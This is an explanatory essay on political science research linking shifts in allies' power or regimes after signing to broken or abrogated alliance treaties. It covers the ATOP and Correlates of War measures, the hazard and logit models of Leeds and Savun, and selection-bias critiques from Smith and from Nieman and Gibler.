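# Power Shifts After Signing as a Predictor of Broken Treaties

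## What counts as breaking a treaty, and how power is measured

An alliance is a written agreement in which states promise one another military help, neutrality, non-aggression or consultation in a conflict or crisis. By most counts, states keep more of these promises than they break. Political scientists have repeatedly found a statistical link between broken promises and changes in a member's power or system of government since the signing. Whether that link holds up depends a good deal on how scholars decide that a state broke a treaty and how they measure power.

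Whether a state has broken a treaty is often not a plain matter of fact, as Italy's conduct in 1914 shows. Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and Italy joined them in the Triple Alliance of 20 May 1882. GHDI's *Triple Alliance with Austria and Italy*, an annotated edition in an online archive of German historical documents, explains that the treaty ran for five years at first. The three governments kept renewing it. When Austria-Hungary went to war with Serbia in the summer of 1914 and the other great powers followed, Italy declared itself neutral. Scholars who count kept and broken alliances code this refusal to fight beside Austria-Hungary as a violation, meaning a failure to do what the treaty requires when the conditions it names arise.

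Italian Prime Minister Antonio Salandra held that Austria-Hungary had broken the treaty first, by taking over Bosnia in 1908 without giving Italy the compensation it was due, according to *Italy and the Outbreak of the War*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The Italian government also resented that its allies had settled on a hard line against Serbia without consulting it. *1882 The Triple Alliance*, a short summary on the reference site GlobalSecurity, says members had to help any partner at war with two or more other great powers, but owed only benevolent neutrality to a partner that had to make war on another power itself. It attributes Italy's freedom to stay out to the neutrality clause. Italian diplomats had laid the basis for this position by insisting more and more firmly since the early 1900s that the alliance was purely defensive, as 1914-1918-online's *War Aims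 and War Aims Discussions Italy* recounts.

A coder therefore has to decide which fact determined Italy's obligation in 1914. If it was that Italy's partners were soon fighting Russia, France and Britain, Italy owed them troops. But if it was that Austria-Hungary had started the war against Serbia, Italy could argue that it owed them neutrality and had stayed neutral. Italy's conduct in May 1915 is harder to defend. It left the alliance and declared war on Austria-Hungary, although the last renewal ran for six years from July 1914. That was a breach on any reading, unless Austria-Hungary's earlier conduct had already released Italy from the treaty.

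### The ways a treaty can end

Italy's exit in 1915 was an abrogation, meaning that one party ended the treaty on its own before the scheduled date. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006), the main study of how alliances end in peacetime, groups abrogation with the violation of a major provision. It separates these cases from renegotiation, in which all parties agree to replace the main obligations with new ones, from alliances that reached their scheduled end, and from alliances that stopped because a member lost its independence to someone other than its ally.

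Leeds and Savun classify two of Austria's alliances differently, even though both ended when Germany annexed Austria in 1938. They count the alliance with Germany as abrogated, because Germany broke its terms. They list the alliance with Hungary and Italy under loss of independence, because neither of those partners had done anything to Austria. Britain's alliance with Poland is also in that category, following the German invasion of 1939.

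Their tally covers 304 two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989.

| How the alliance ended | What happened | Number | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry at term | The alliance reached its scheduled end | 47 | 7.9 years |
| Loss of independence | A member could no longer run its own foreign policy | 33 | 11.2 years |
| Violation or abrogation | A member broke a major provision or quit early | 105 | 8.8 years |
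| Renegotiation | The members agreed on new main obligations | 75 | 14.3 years |
| No ending recorded | The alliance was still in force in 2001, or a new treaty carried on the same obligations | 44 | not calculated |

Withdrawal has no separate row. It differs sharply from violation in law, since a state that withdraws follows the procedure the treaty provides. Most treaties contain such a procedure. For those that don't, thirteen articles of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supply default rules on termination, denunciation and withdrawal (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). Leeds and Savun's rule refers only to abrogation before the "scheduled termination". Read literally, it could count a state that gave proper notice as a treaty-breaker. That would inflate the 105, but the published categories don't show by how much.

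Alliances that ran to term had the shortest average duration, shorter even than those a member broke. States often sign for a few years, do what they promised and let the agreement lapse. The Triple Alliance, by contrast, lasted 33 years and ended with Italy at war with Austria-Hungary. Earlier researchers had used duration as evidence of reliability. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz, for example, found in 1996 that alliances involving democracies last longer, and tied this to democratic leaders' incentives to keep their commitments. Leeds and Savun call duration "a noisy proxy for alliance violation", and their averages support this.

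An alliance's expiry on schedule doesn't show that its members were still on good terms, either. Some of the 47 alliances had served their purpose, but in others a member had lost interest, waited for the end date and declined to renew. Leeds and Savun call both outcomes fulfilment, which is fair because the members kept their promises, though the label reveals little about the relationship between them.

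### The ATOP dataset

Judging whether a state broke a promise requires a record of what it promised. The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset, which Brett Ashley Leeds and three colleagues introduced in 2002, provides that record for alliances. Version 5.1 covers agreements signed between 1815 and 2018, according to the data catalogue of the Quality of Government (QoG) Institute in Gothenburg. The coders read each treaty for five kinds of pledge, and one treaty may contain several. The documentation for *atop_alliance* in peacesciencer, a software tool for conflict researchers, lists the five as defence, offence, neutrality, non-aggression and consultation.

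Whether a state has broken a treaty depends on what it promised. A state that promised only neutrality keeps its word by staying out of a war, but a count based on who joined the fighting would treat it as having broken the treaty. Such counts had put reliability at about 25%. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) compared conduct with the treaty texts and found that members honoured 74.5% of 110 alliances invoked by war between 1816 and 1944. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018), which covered wars up to 2003, put the figure at 50%, with a sharp difference between earlier and later periods. The newest estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is about two-thirds over two centuries.

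Dating the end of an alliance takes rules as well. ATOP's coders start from what the member governments said at the time. Kenya took no active part in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia in 1977–78, but Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed their defence pact afterwards, so the coders keep it in force. Where the record is silent, they fall back on defaults:

- An alliance that needed active renewal ends on its expiry date.
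- A clear violation of a major provision ends the alliance, unless the members chose to carry on.
- A break in diplomatic relations ends it.
- So does a new treaty between the same states that absorbs all the old provisions or contradicts a major one.

The coders do not treat a revolution by itself as the end of an alliance. They end Russia's alliances in 1917 because the Soviet government announced that it was abrogating them, but they let the Soviet Union's agreements continue after 1991 because the Russian government undertook to continue them. If they had ended every alliance at each revolution, the coding itself would have created a statistical link between new regimes and broken treaties, and the finding about changes of government would have meant little.

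Leeds and Savun's sample is narrower than ATOP. They drop pure non-aggression pacts, which require no active coordination, and alliances with three or more members, because the members may leave on different dates. The Triple Alliance is therefore absent from their table. Their 304 cases consist of 285 alliances and 19 later phases of agreements that members substantially amended.

Leeds and Savun also code each alliance as a unit, without trying to identify which member broke it. They judged that nobody could reliably sort out the accusations across hundreds of cases, because each side has a motive to blame the other, as Salandra did. Their data can therefore show that an alliance broke after one of its members changed, but not that the changed member broke it.

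*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), a study of wartime conduct, instead examines whether states act as promised once a war triggers their treaty obligations. Leeds and Savun can also count broken alliances that were never tested by war, because a government can abrogate a treaty in peacetime.

### The capability share

Most of these studies measure power with an index from the Correlates of War project, a long-running effort to compile data on war and the states that fight it. The index goes by the initials CINC, and capability share is a plainer name for it. It combines six measures: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. For each measure, the compilers divide the state's amount by the world total. Then they average the six results:

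capability share = (x₁/W₁ + x₂/W₂ + x₃/W₃ + x₄/W₄ + x₅/W₅ + x₆/W₆) ÷ 6

Here x is the state's amount on a given measure and W is the world total. Suppose a state has 20% of the world's people and 20% of its town-dwellers, but only 5% of its soldiers, military spending, steel and energy use. Its share is (20 + 20 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) ÷ 6, or 10%. A state with 10% of everything gets the same score, even though it has twice as many soldiers and spends twice as much on its military.

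One weakness of the index is that it adds up measures of size with equal weights. It leaves out nuclear weapons, the quality of arms and training, wealth per head, geography and the skill of commanders. Steel output was a good sign of military potential in 1914 but is a much poorer one for a state whose economy relies on software. The index's advantage is that it covers nearly every state for nearly two centuries. Leeds and Savun add that shares are easy to compare across time because they need no correction for inflation or population growth.

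A state's share of world capability can change even when its own capabilities do not. Suppose a state holds 10% of world capability and its own figures stay the same while the world total on every measure grows by 12%. Its share falls to 10 ÷ 112, or about 8.9%. That is a relative drop of 10.7%, enough to pass the 10% line at which Leeds and Savun record a significant change in power.

This power shift is relative to all states. If the ally's capabilities did not change over the same years, its share fell by the same proportion, and the balance between the two states is the same as on the day they signed.

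The example also shows the difference between a percentage and a percentage point. A share that goes from 10% to 8.9% has fallen by 1.1 percentage points, or by 10.7% of its starting value. Leeds and Savun's threshold refers to the proportional figure, so a small state can cross it with a very small change in its share of world capability. For example, a fall from 0.10% to 0.08% is a drop of 20%.

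### Polity scores

Researchers usually classify systems of government using Polity, a dataset that rates each state's political institutions every year. It has two eleven-point scales, one for democracy and one for autocracy. Leeds and Savun compare each member's ratings with those in the year of signing and record a change when the difference is at least two points. They reached the same interpretation with thresholds of one and three points. They treat a state as democratic if it scores six or more on the democracy scale.

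Polity measures institutions, so it does not register an election that brings the opposition to power under an unchanged constitution, even if the new leaders detest the alliance. It does register a coup that abolishes parliament, even if the generals like the alliance as it is. Leeds and Savun reason that new ways of making policy tend to produce new policies. That is plausible on average, but the score is still a proxy for their real interest, whether the allies still want compatible things. They enter zeros for a state under foreign occupation or without a functioning central authority, and they leave the rating blank for a state in transition, which is often when an alliance is in most doubt.

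### Predicted probabilities and hazard rates

Studies of this kind report their results in one of two forms. One is a predicted probability. The researcher fits an equation to the recorded cases and calculates the chance of a violation with each factor set at a typical value. She then changes one factor, say from "power stayed the same" to "power changed", and calculates the chance again. If it goes from 10% to 25%, it has risen by 15 percentage points, or by 150%, which is equally correct but sounds far more alarming.

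A hazard rate is the risk that an agreement ends at a given time, if it has lasted until then. If 100 alliances reach their tenth anniversary and four break during the following year, the hazard for that year is 4%. Alliances that ended earlier are not counted. A factor that raises the hazard by 50% would bring it to 6%. Over ten years, about 34 alliances in 100 would break at a steady 4% a year, compared with about 46 at 6%.

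Leeds and Savun estimate hazards because many alliances in their sample never broke, and leaving those out or assuming they lasted forever would distort the results. They count an alliance still in force at the end of 2001 as having survived until then, with its eventual fate unknown. They treat alliances that ended without a violation similarly. When they estimate the hazard of violation, they count an alliance that its members renegotiated in year eight as unbroken for eight years and then drop it from the analysis.

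This works properly only if the risks are independent of one another after accounting for the measured factors. Leeds and Savun make that assumption explicitly, but also give a reason to doubt it: a government that can credibly threaten to leave is in a good position to demand better terms. In some of the 75 renegotiations, a partner may have prevented a violation by agreeing to such terms.

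## The case that treaties break because circumstances change after signing

Alliances burden their members even if no war comes. Governments spend time and political capital negotiating them, and afterwards have to consult each other, plan together and give up some freedom in foreign policy. If the treaty's conditions arise, a member must either fight a war or abandon an ally. Leeds and Savun reason that a government will join an alliance only if it expects the benefits to outweigh these burdens. Therefore, when they sign, most governments intend to keep the treaty.

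Scholars who build mathematical models of alliances had already drawn a similar conclusion. In their models, a government that accepts the expense of an alliance shows potential attackers how much it values its partner. Breaking the promise later can also damage its leader's reputation, since foreign governments and the public at home may come to doubt the leader's credibility and competence. Brett Ashley Leeds starts from these models in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*. If the expense and the risk to reputation deter insincere governments, the alliances that exist should be fairly reliable, and the ones that fail need explaining. She argues that either the state had little to lose by breaking its word or something had changed since it formed the alliance.

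Let V be the benefits a government still expects from an alliance minus the burdens it still expects to bear, and let K be the penalty for breaking it. The government keeps its promise as long as V + K is above zero. V is positive at signing and K is never negative, so the government has no reason to break the treaty if nothing changes. It breaks the treaty only if V falls below −K. If V starts at 3 and K is 4, in arbitrary units, the alliance must lose more than 7 units of value before the government breaks it. If K is 1, the loss must exceed 4 units.

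A government can therefore stay in an alliance that is no longer useful to it. At V = −2 and K = 4, it would refuse to sign the same treaty today but still honours the one it has. Leeds and Savun likewise argue that leaders may keep up alliances they would not be willing to form anew. If this is right, alliances should break more often after a member changes, though many could still survive.

The argument also assumes, as Leeds and Savun state openly, that leaders' expectations at signing are correct on average. Individual leaders can still be badly wrong. Syria and Libya agreed in 1980 on an alliance meant to bring complete military integration, but it soon failed because they disagreed about how to carry it out. That failure did not require a change in either country's power or system of government. A government might also sign as a bluff, hoping that the treaty will scare off an attacker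 and that no one will ever invoke it. The modellers answer that bluffing is burdensome, which is more convincing for a treaty that a parliament has to ratify than for an exchange of diplomatic notes. About a quarter of the alliances in Leeds and Savun's sample rest on such informal documents.

If leaders form sensible expectations, they should allow for changes they can foresee, so the changes that break alliances should mostly be surprises. But the capability share measures only how a state's power changed, not what its government had expected.

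### Why gains and losses of power both matter

A loss of power is the easier case to explain. A weakened ally deters fewer enemies and contributes less to a joint defence, so its partner has less reason to stay in the alliance. The weakened state may want to leave too. Leeds and Savun point out that it can no longer safely take on the same commitments and is less likely to win any war the treaty brings it into.

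A state that has grown stronger can deter attackers with its own forces, so its ally adds less to its security. The state still has to consult the ally and coordinate policy with it. Leeds and Savun expect such a state to start valuing its autonomy more than the ally's help. They predict that a large change in either member's power, up or down, makes an alliance more likely to end early.

A shift in power can break a two-party alliance even when it gives one member more reason to stay, because either member can end the alliance. A state that has lost power needs protection more than it used to, and the partner of a rising state now has a better ally, but the other member may still want to leave. Suppose an alliance is worth 3 units to each of two states, and one of them then grows so strong that the alliance is worth −1 to it and 7 to its partner. The total is still 6, but the stronger state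 will leave if the penalty for doing so is below 1.

In the same example, the partner could give up 3 of its 7 units, through trade, bases or support on another issue, and both states would again be better off inside the alliance than outside it. By this reasoning, a power shift should often lead to new terms, and members should break the treaty only when they fail to agree on them. Leeds and Savun expected power shifts to make both violation and renegotiation more likely.

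### What the earlier tests left out

Walt (1997), in *Why alliances endure or collapse*, had already argued that alliances often collapse when members' perceptions of threat change, when they gain other ways to protect themselves, or when they begin to doubt their partners. Leeds and Savun agree with his general framework but describe his evidence as anecdotal.

Morrow (1991), in *Alliances and Asymmetry*, argued that states whose power is changing are more likely to end their alliances. Leeds and Savun report that his statistical test supported this. Bennett (1997), in *Testing Alternative Models of Alliance Duration*, then compared several explanations that earlier researchers had tested separately. One was that states ally to pool their military strength. Another, which Morrow favoured, was that a major power protects a minor one in return for some non-military benefit. The others concerned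 domestic politics and the institutions that an alliance builds up as it ages. Bennett applied a hazard model to 207 alliances and found no statistically significant link between changes of regime and the end of an alliance. He also found no support for a related hypothesis about allies' power relative to their enemies'.

Morrow and Bennett both divided the life of each alliance into five-year periods and asked whether a change within a period was associated with the alliance ending in that period. That differs from asking whether the members still resemble the states that signed. If a state's capability share falls by 4% in each of four successive periods, no period contains a large change, but after twenty years the share is 15% lower than at signing. If the share instead falls by 15% in one period and recovers in the next, a five-year test registers two large changes, although the state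 ends up as strong as when it signed.

The changed-conditions argument holds that a government signs because the alliance is worth having under the conditions at the time, and reconsiders when those conditions are gone. Testing it requires comparing later conditions with those at signing. Leeds and Savun wrote in 2006 that they knew of no large statistical study of alliance termination that had tested the argument this way. Leeds had made the same comparison in 2003, but for promises that governments were called on to keep in war.

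### Promises that came due in war, 1816–1944

*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* examines 143 decisions by individual states, each made after a war had triggered the state's treaty obligations. The states honoured their commitments in 115 cases, or about 80%, and broke them in 28. The older estimate of 74.5% counted whole alliances rather than each member's decision.

Leeds used a logit model, the standard tool for outcomes that can go only two ways. If p is the probability of a violation, the model has the form

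log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (power changed) + b₂ × (institutions changed) + …

Each bracketed term for a change equals 1 if the change has occurred since signing and 0 otherwise. Power counts as changed at the 10% threshold that Leeds and Savun also use. The computer finds the values of b that best fit the 143 decisions, and the researcher converts the result into probabilities.

The predicted probability of a violation is 6% for a state whose power has not changed and 41% for one whose power has, with other factors held constant. A power shift therefore adds 35 percentage points, compared with 24 for a change in political institutions. Leeds found that gains and losses of power both matter. She also found more violations by major powers and by non-democracies, which in her view face weaker consequences for breaking a promise.

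An effect this large is unusual in the study of international politics. Even so, at the values Leeds used for the other factors, a state whose power has shifted has a 41% chance of breaking its promise, so it is still more likely to keep it. The 6% figure for states whose power has not shifted is just as important to the argument. If many governments signed alliances they never intended to honour, states would probably break their promises fairly often even when nothing had changed. The low rate suggests that such insincere promises are rare, at least among alliances that a war put to the test.

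The model correctly classifies 96% of the kept promises but only 46% of the broken ones. Applied to the 143 decisions, those percentages give the following results.

| What the state did | Model predicts a kept promise | Model predicts a violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its promise | 110 | 5 | 115 |
| Broke its promise | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Total | 125 | 18 | 143 |

The model is right in 123 cases, or 86%. Predicting that every state would keep its word would be right in 115, or 80%, so the model's improvement in overall accuracy is modest. Its predictions of violations are more impressive. Of the 18 violations it predicted, 13 occurred, a success rate of 72%, when only one in five decisions in the sample was a violation.

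Researchers usually count a case as a predicted violation when its probability is above 50%. If Leeds followed this practice, a power shift alone, at 41%, would not be enough. The state would also need another risk factor, such as a change in its institutions. That may be one reason the model misses 15 of the 28 broken promises. Some misses may instead have followed a change that neither the capability share nor the Polity score measures. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* later looked at one such change, the arrival of leaders who depend on different domestic supporters from their predecessors. In other cases, nothing important may have changed and the state may never have meant to fight.

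Twenty-eight violations are few for a model with several explanatory factors. Recoding a few disputed cases, such as Italy's neutrality in 1914, could noticeably change the estimates. Decisions made in the same war also resemble one another because the governments were reacting to the same events, so the sample contains less information than 143 unrelated decisions would.

### Alliances that ended early, 1816–2001

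Most alliances never face a war that triggers them. To find out whether power shifts also matter in peacetime, Leeds and Savun followed their 304 two-member alliances year by year. They call an ending premature if a member broke the treaty or the members renegotiated it, which happened in 180 cases. Their figures below come from the June 2006 manuscript. The abstract of the published version, *Terminating Alliances* (2007), describes the same kind of sample and method and reports the same pattern for changes in power, institutions and outside alliances. Park and Hendry (2015), who listed political science articles by statistical model, also record that the published version uses a Cox model, as the manuscript does.

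Leeds and Savun needed a method that could handle several possible endings, because a factor that leads states to break alliances may have no influence on whether they renegotiate them. They used a competing-risks model, which works like this:

1. They split each alliance into years. Enough data existed for 289 of the 304 alliances, which gave them 3,878 alliance-years. For every year they recorded whether either member's power had crossed the 10% threshold, along with the other factors they wanted to test.
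2. They assumed that every alliance faces four risks at once: expiry at term, a member's loss of independence, violation and renegotiation. Whichever happens first ends the alliance, and nobody can observe when the others would have happened.
3. They picked one ending, such as violation, and dropped each alliance that ended in some other way from the date it ended.
4. At every age at which some alliance broke, they compared the broken alliance with all the others that had lasted at least as long. If the broken ones were unusually likely to contain a member whose power had changed, the estimated effect of a power shift went up.
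5. They repeated the procedure for renegotiation, and again for both premature endings together.

The comparison by age is the distinctive feature of the Cox model. It treats the hazard as a product:

hazard at age t = baseline hazard at age t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the recorded factors, and the b's are their estimated coefficients. Researchers do not have to assume in advance whether alliances become more or less likely to break as they age, because the model compares alliances only with others that have lasted equally long.

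Suppose ten alliances reach their fifth anniversary and one breaks soon afterwards. In four of the ten, a member's power has changed. If power shifts made no difference, there would be a 40% chance that the broken alliance was one of those four. If a power shift multiplies the hazard by 2.54, the chance is 63%. The model's estimate is the multiplier that best fits all the breaks in the data.

The manuscript gives the following coefficients for a power shift. The hazard multiplier is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the coefficient. The approximate 95% ranges come from the standard errors.

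| Ending | Coefficient | Standard error | Change in hazard | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation or renegotiation | 0.632 | 0.237 | +88% | +18% to +199% |
| Violation or abrogation only | 0.934 | 0.307 | +154% | +39% to +365% |
| Renegotiation only | 0.264 | 0.363 | +30% | −36% to +165% |

Leeds and Savun themselves report the 88%, but the 154% for violation alone is more relevant to broken treaties. It means that an alliance in which either member's power has changed is about two and a half times as likely to break in a given year as an alliance of the same age in which neither has, other things being equal. How much that matters depends on the starting risk. The sample contains 105 violations in roughly 3,900 alliance-years, or just under 3% a year. If the risk without a power shift were 2% a year, about 18 alliances in 100 would break within ten years, assuming nothing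 else ended them first. With a power shift from the start, about 41 would break.

The ranges are wide, so the 154% figure is only a rough estimate. The data are compatible with a risk of violation that is 40% higher and with one that is more than four times as high, though even a 40% increase would be meaningful.

Leeds and Savun acknowledge that the 10% threshold is arbitrary. They tried thresholds from 5% to 30% and drew the same conclusion about power and premature endings each time. They also checked whether the effects stayed proportional as alliances aged, which the Cox model requires, and found no systematic problem in the models of violation and premature termination.

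The coding limits the result because a single yes-or-no variable covers a gain or a loss by either member, so the estimate averages very different situations. Capability shares also drift over the decades, so probably few old alliances remain in which neither member's share has moved by a tenth. With so few unchanged old alliances for comparison, most of the information about power shifts must come from fairly young ones.

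### Why renegotiation looks different

Leeds and Savun expected the conditions behind violations to produce new agreements as well, but they found no statistically significant effect of power shifts on renegotiation.

The estimates are too imprecise to show that power shifts cause states to break treaties but not to renegotiate them. The range for renegotiation runs from a fall of about a third to more than a doubling. The two coefficients differ by 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.48 if the estimates are independent, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

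Part of the trouble may be that renegotiation covers several kinds of events. It includes allies replacing a promise to consult with a promise to fight for each other, as well as allies doing the reverse. Leeds and Savun separated these cases and found that the 39 renegotiations that weakened obligations looked more like violations, but they were wary of drawing conclusions from so few. Chen's 2016 dissertation, *Holding Hands While Parting Ways*, observes that few scholars have asked why allies amend their obligations, and likewise traces members' dissatisfaction to changes in their security environment at home and abroad.

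Another comparison is more favourable to the changed-conditions argument. Leeds and Savun tested the same factors on alliances that expired on schedule and found that power shifts had no significant effect. If power shifts were merely a sign of turbulent times when all kinds of alliances end, one might expect them to predict scheduled expiry too. This is weak evidence for the argument, because only 47 alliances expired on schedule.

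### How far the evidence shows cause

Power shifts are associated with broken promises both when war triggers a treaty and when governments decide in peacetime whether to keep one. But the two studies are not fully independent. They share an author, use the same index of power, and cover overlapping years, so a mistake in the index or an odd feature of nineteenth-century diplomacy would affect both.

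The causation might also run the other way, with a failing alliance leading to the power shift. Two of the six parts of the capability share are military spending and military personnel, which a government can increase quickly. Suppose a state with 5% of the world total on every measure raises its military spending and troop numbers by a little over 30% because it no longer trusts its ally. Its capability share rises by just over 10%, even if its economy and population stay the same. If the alliance breaks a year later, the data show a power shift followed by a violation, even though the alliance was failing before the shift. Leeds and Savun recognise this problem with new outside alliances, which some states seek because they already want to leave an old one. The same reasoning applies to rearmament. In the wartime study, mobilisation could have a similar effect if the capability figures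 come from the year the war began.

A third factor could also cause both changes. Defeat in war can reduce a state's power, bring down its government and discredit its foreign policy all at once. Leeds and Savun measure the first two and hold them constant, but they do not measure the third. Their method also compares alliances of the same age regardless of when they existed. It compares a five-year-old alliance in 1940 with a five-year-old alliance in 1890, although in 1940 capability shares were changing fast and treaties were collapsing across Europe for many reasons. The manuscript's main model includes changes in threat and in outside alliances, which should account for some of this difference, but it has no separate term for the period.

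The sample is also limited to alliances that governments agreed to sign. A government that expected its partner to become much stronger might have refused to sign, or insisted on a short-term treaty. The estimates therefore apply to power shifts that the allies failed to foresee or decided to risk. They do not show what effect a random power shift would have.

Even if power shifts do cause violations, they may do so because a state that has become stronger has less to fear from an angry former partner, so K falls. Leeds and Savun instead emphasise that the alliance loses value, so V falls. If K falls, a state might still find the alliance as useful as ever for most purposes but break it on the one occasion when keeping it would be especially burdensome. Leeds's own finding that major powers are more likely to violate their treaties fits this explanation, since she attributes it to the milder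 consequences they face. Cabinet papers might show which consideration mattered more to a particular government, but in the statistics both would appear as the same positive coefficient for a change in power.

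## The case that broken promises depend on who is tested and who can escape

All 143 decisions in Leeds's wartime study come from alliances that ended up in a war, usually because some government decided to attack. If that government can guess which victims' allies will stay out of the war, it will prefer those victims, and studies of wartime promises will then overrepresent unreliable alliances.

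Alastair Smith made this argument in a 1995 article, *Alliance Formation and War*. The puzzle behind it, as Stephen Long explains in *A Winning Proposition?*, was that the modellers' theories left almost no room for violations, yet states had broken about a quarter of the alliances whose terms applied. James Fearon, another of the modellers, suggested among other things that a government's incentives to fight may change after it commits itself, the idea Leeds later developed. Smith thought the alliances whose terms applied were an unrepresentative sample.

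### How attackers choose which promises to test

Smith's model has three states: a possible attacker A, a possible victim B, and B's ally C.

1. B and C form an alliance only if it benefits them both, so C will usually want to keep its promise.
2. A estimates how likely C is to fight for B. If C looks dependable, A tends to leave B alone, and C's promise never comes due.
3. If C looks doubtful, A is more likely to attack. B then decides whether to resist, which also depends on how far it trusts C.
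4. If B resists, C has to fight or break its word. A attacked partly because it expected C to stay out, and often it was right.

A record of wartime promises contains only the alliances that reach the fourth step. Those that scared off every attacker are missing from it.

The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 pairs of states have defence pacts. In 80 firm pairs, the ally has a 95% chance of fighting if its partner is attacked, and in 20 weak pairs, it has a 40% chance. If attackers chose their targets at random, allies would keep about 84% of the promises tested. If attackers instead targeted one in twenty of the firm pairs and half of the weak ones, there would be four wars against firm pairs and ten against weak pairs. Allies would then keep their promises in about 56% of the wars, even though each ally would be as likely to fight as before.

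By itself, this explains why the overall rate of violation looks high, but not why, among promises that came due, states whose power had shifted broke theirs so much more often than the rest. To explain that difference, attackers must also be responding to power shifts, which makes the direction of any bias in the statistics hard to predict.

Suppose half of all allies have had a power shift, and half, independently, have a weakness that attackers can see and scholars can't, such as a private quarrel between the two governments. An ally with neither problem breaks its promise 5% of the time, an ally with one problem 30%, and an ally with both 55%. Across all alliances, a power shift raises the rate of broken promises by 25 percentage points. But if attackers strike wherever they see at least one problem, every tested ally without a power shift has the hidden weakness, so the gap among tested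 allies is only 12.5 points. This selection makes power shifts look less important than they are. If attackers mostly wait until an ally has both problems, the data overstate the effect of power shifts.

Leeds put the predicted probability of violation at 6% for allies whose power had not changed but whom an attacker tested anyway. This figure counts against the strongest version of the selection argument. If attackers were good at finding weak promises, these allies should have been less reliable.

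The victim can also spot an unreliable ally, and may give way before a war starts. Johnson and Wolford (2022) use a mathematical model of crisis bargaining in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*. In their model, the signs of unreliability that provoke a dispute also lead alliance members to make concessions rather than risk war. Czechoslovakia fits this pattern. When France abandoned it in 1938, it surrendered its border regions to Germany without fighting, so a record limited to wars omits the French promise.

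Concessions like these remove from the data weak alliances that attackers had selected. If six of the ten weak pairs in the earlier example concede, four firm and four weak pairs fight, and the share of kept promises rises back to about 68%. The degree to which wars over-sample weak promises therefore depends on both how well attackers choose and how often threatened states back down.

### Leeds's test of original targets

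Leeds devised a test for Smith's effect in her own data. An attacker can study its chosen victim's alliances, but it has much less control over which other states join the war later. If Smith is right, allies should abandon the original target of a war more often than they abandon other belligerents.

Violation rates differed by whether the ally in need was an original target, but the difference weakened once Leeds added changes in power and political institutions to the model. When Long reran the analysis on the same cases with one more variable, whether the ally was an original target had no statistically significant effect, while changes in power and in political institutions still predicted violation.

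Leeds used original-target status as a proxy for whatever attackers knew about an alliance that her other variables missed. If attackers had good private information, this proxy should still have predicted violations after she controlled for the visible changes. Its predictive power faded, which suggests that attackers relied largely on information scholars can also look up. But with only 28 violations in the sample, a real, moderate effect could easily go undetected.

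The result is consistent with both explanations. Someone who believes that changed conditions break treaties can say that the changes made the allies unreliable, and that being the original target only seemed to matter because those victims tended to have allies that had changed. A defender of Smith can reply that attackers chose those victims because they had noticed the changes. Leeds herself accepted that alliances weakened by such changes may attract more challenges, because other governments can see the changes too. Both accounts could be true of the same case. If a state's power shifts, an attacker notices and strikes its ally, and the state stays out, then the shift helped to cause both the war and the broken promise.

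The comparison is also flawed because a government planning a war will probably sound out its allies first, so the attackers' alliances in the sample may be unusually firm. The allies of original targets would then look unreliable by comparison, even if they were ordinary. Smith's mechanism also cannot explain some famous cases, such as Italy staying out of the war in 1914 when its ally Austria-Hungary was the attacker.

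Statisticians often deal with such problems by estimating how cases enter the sample along with what happens to them afterwards. One such model, which Long considered, has two stages, forming an alliance and deciding to honour it. He rejected it because, as Leeds had also pointed out, a dispute has to arise in between and then escalate to war, so a realistic model would need four stages. He added that the common tests for selection are problematic in samples this small.

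Leeds and Savun's peacetime study avoids part of the difficulty, since attackers did not decide which alliances were in the sample. The link they found between power shifts and violations is probably the best reply to Smith, but it is incomplete because members of some alliances in the sample were far more tempted to break their promises than members of others.

### Danger and the opportunity to renege

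A treaty between two states is easy to keep when nobody threatens them. Nieman and Gibler build on this point in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences* (Journal of Politics, 2023), using data on alliances that ended between 1920 and 2001 to conclude that reliability depends on how threatening the surroundings are. They mainly dispute the belief that democracies make better allies, attributing democracies' apparent reliability to their clustering in peaceful regions.

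In an essay for the website Political Violence at a Glance, Nieman and Gibler argue that members of an alliance in a hostile region are more likely to have to call on it, and so more likely to find that a partner won't act. Members in a peaceful region seldom need to call on their allies, so those allies have few chances to break their promises. Nieman and Gibler attribute reliability to "strategic geopolitical context and opportunities to renege" rather than to domestic institutions.

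Their method is to model a state's type of government and its surroundings jointly, instead of entering both as separate causes in one equation. Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, a closely related paper, use a split-population logistic model. Models of this family assume that a sample mixes cases that are really at risk of an event with cases that are not, and they estimate two things together:

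chance of the event = chance of being at risk × chance of the event if at risk

The formula shows how governments that face more danger can look less reliable. Suppose allies everywhere break half of their promises when tested. In a peaceful region where 2% of alliances face a serious test, 1% break. In a dangerous region where 30% face one, 15% break. A scholar who ignored the region would conclude that governments in the dangerous one are fifteen times as unreliable, although both groups break their promises at the same rate when tested.

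In a draft with the same title as the article, Gibler and Nieman (2019) distinguished alliances meant to deter an attack from alliances that serve as a channel for other goals, and found the deterrent ones particularly unreliable. This is a stronger claim than that dangerous regions bring more tests, because it implies that governments there are also less likely to keep their promises when tested. The two explanations are hard to distinguish using data on how alliances ended, since a pact that breaks in a dangerous region may have failed the only test it ever faced or passed several before failing the last.

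Danger could also explain some of the association between power shifts and violations. States in dangerous regions arm, mobilise and lose territory, which can change their capability shares, and their alliances have more occasions to break. Leeds and Savun's control for changes in threat would not fully account for this, because a pact signed in a region that stays dangerous shows no change. Some of the 154% increase in the hazard could therefore come from constant danger. However, Nieman and Gibler's argument is about systems of government, and they do not claim that controlling for danger eliminates the effect of power shifts.

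### The odds of winning

A government that meant its promise may still balk at joining a losing war. Leeds had remarked that the leader of a minor power might be especially keen to avoid one, and Long extended the point to all states. In his view, a government deciding whether to help looks for credible evidence of how much it would lose by fighting, and some of the best public evidence is its ally's record in earlier wars.

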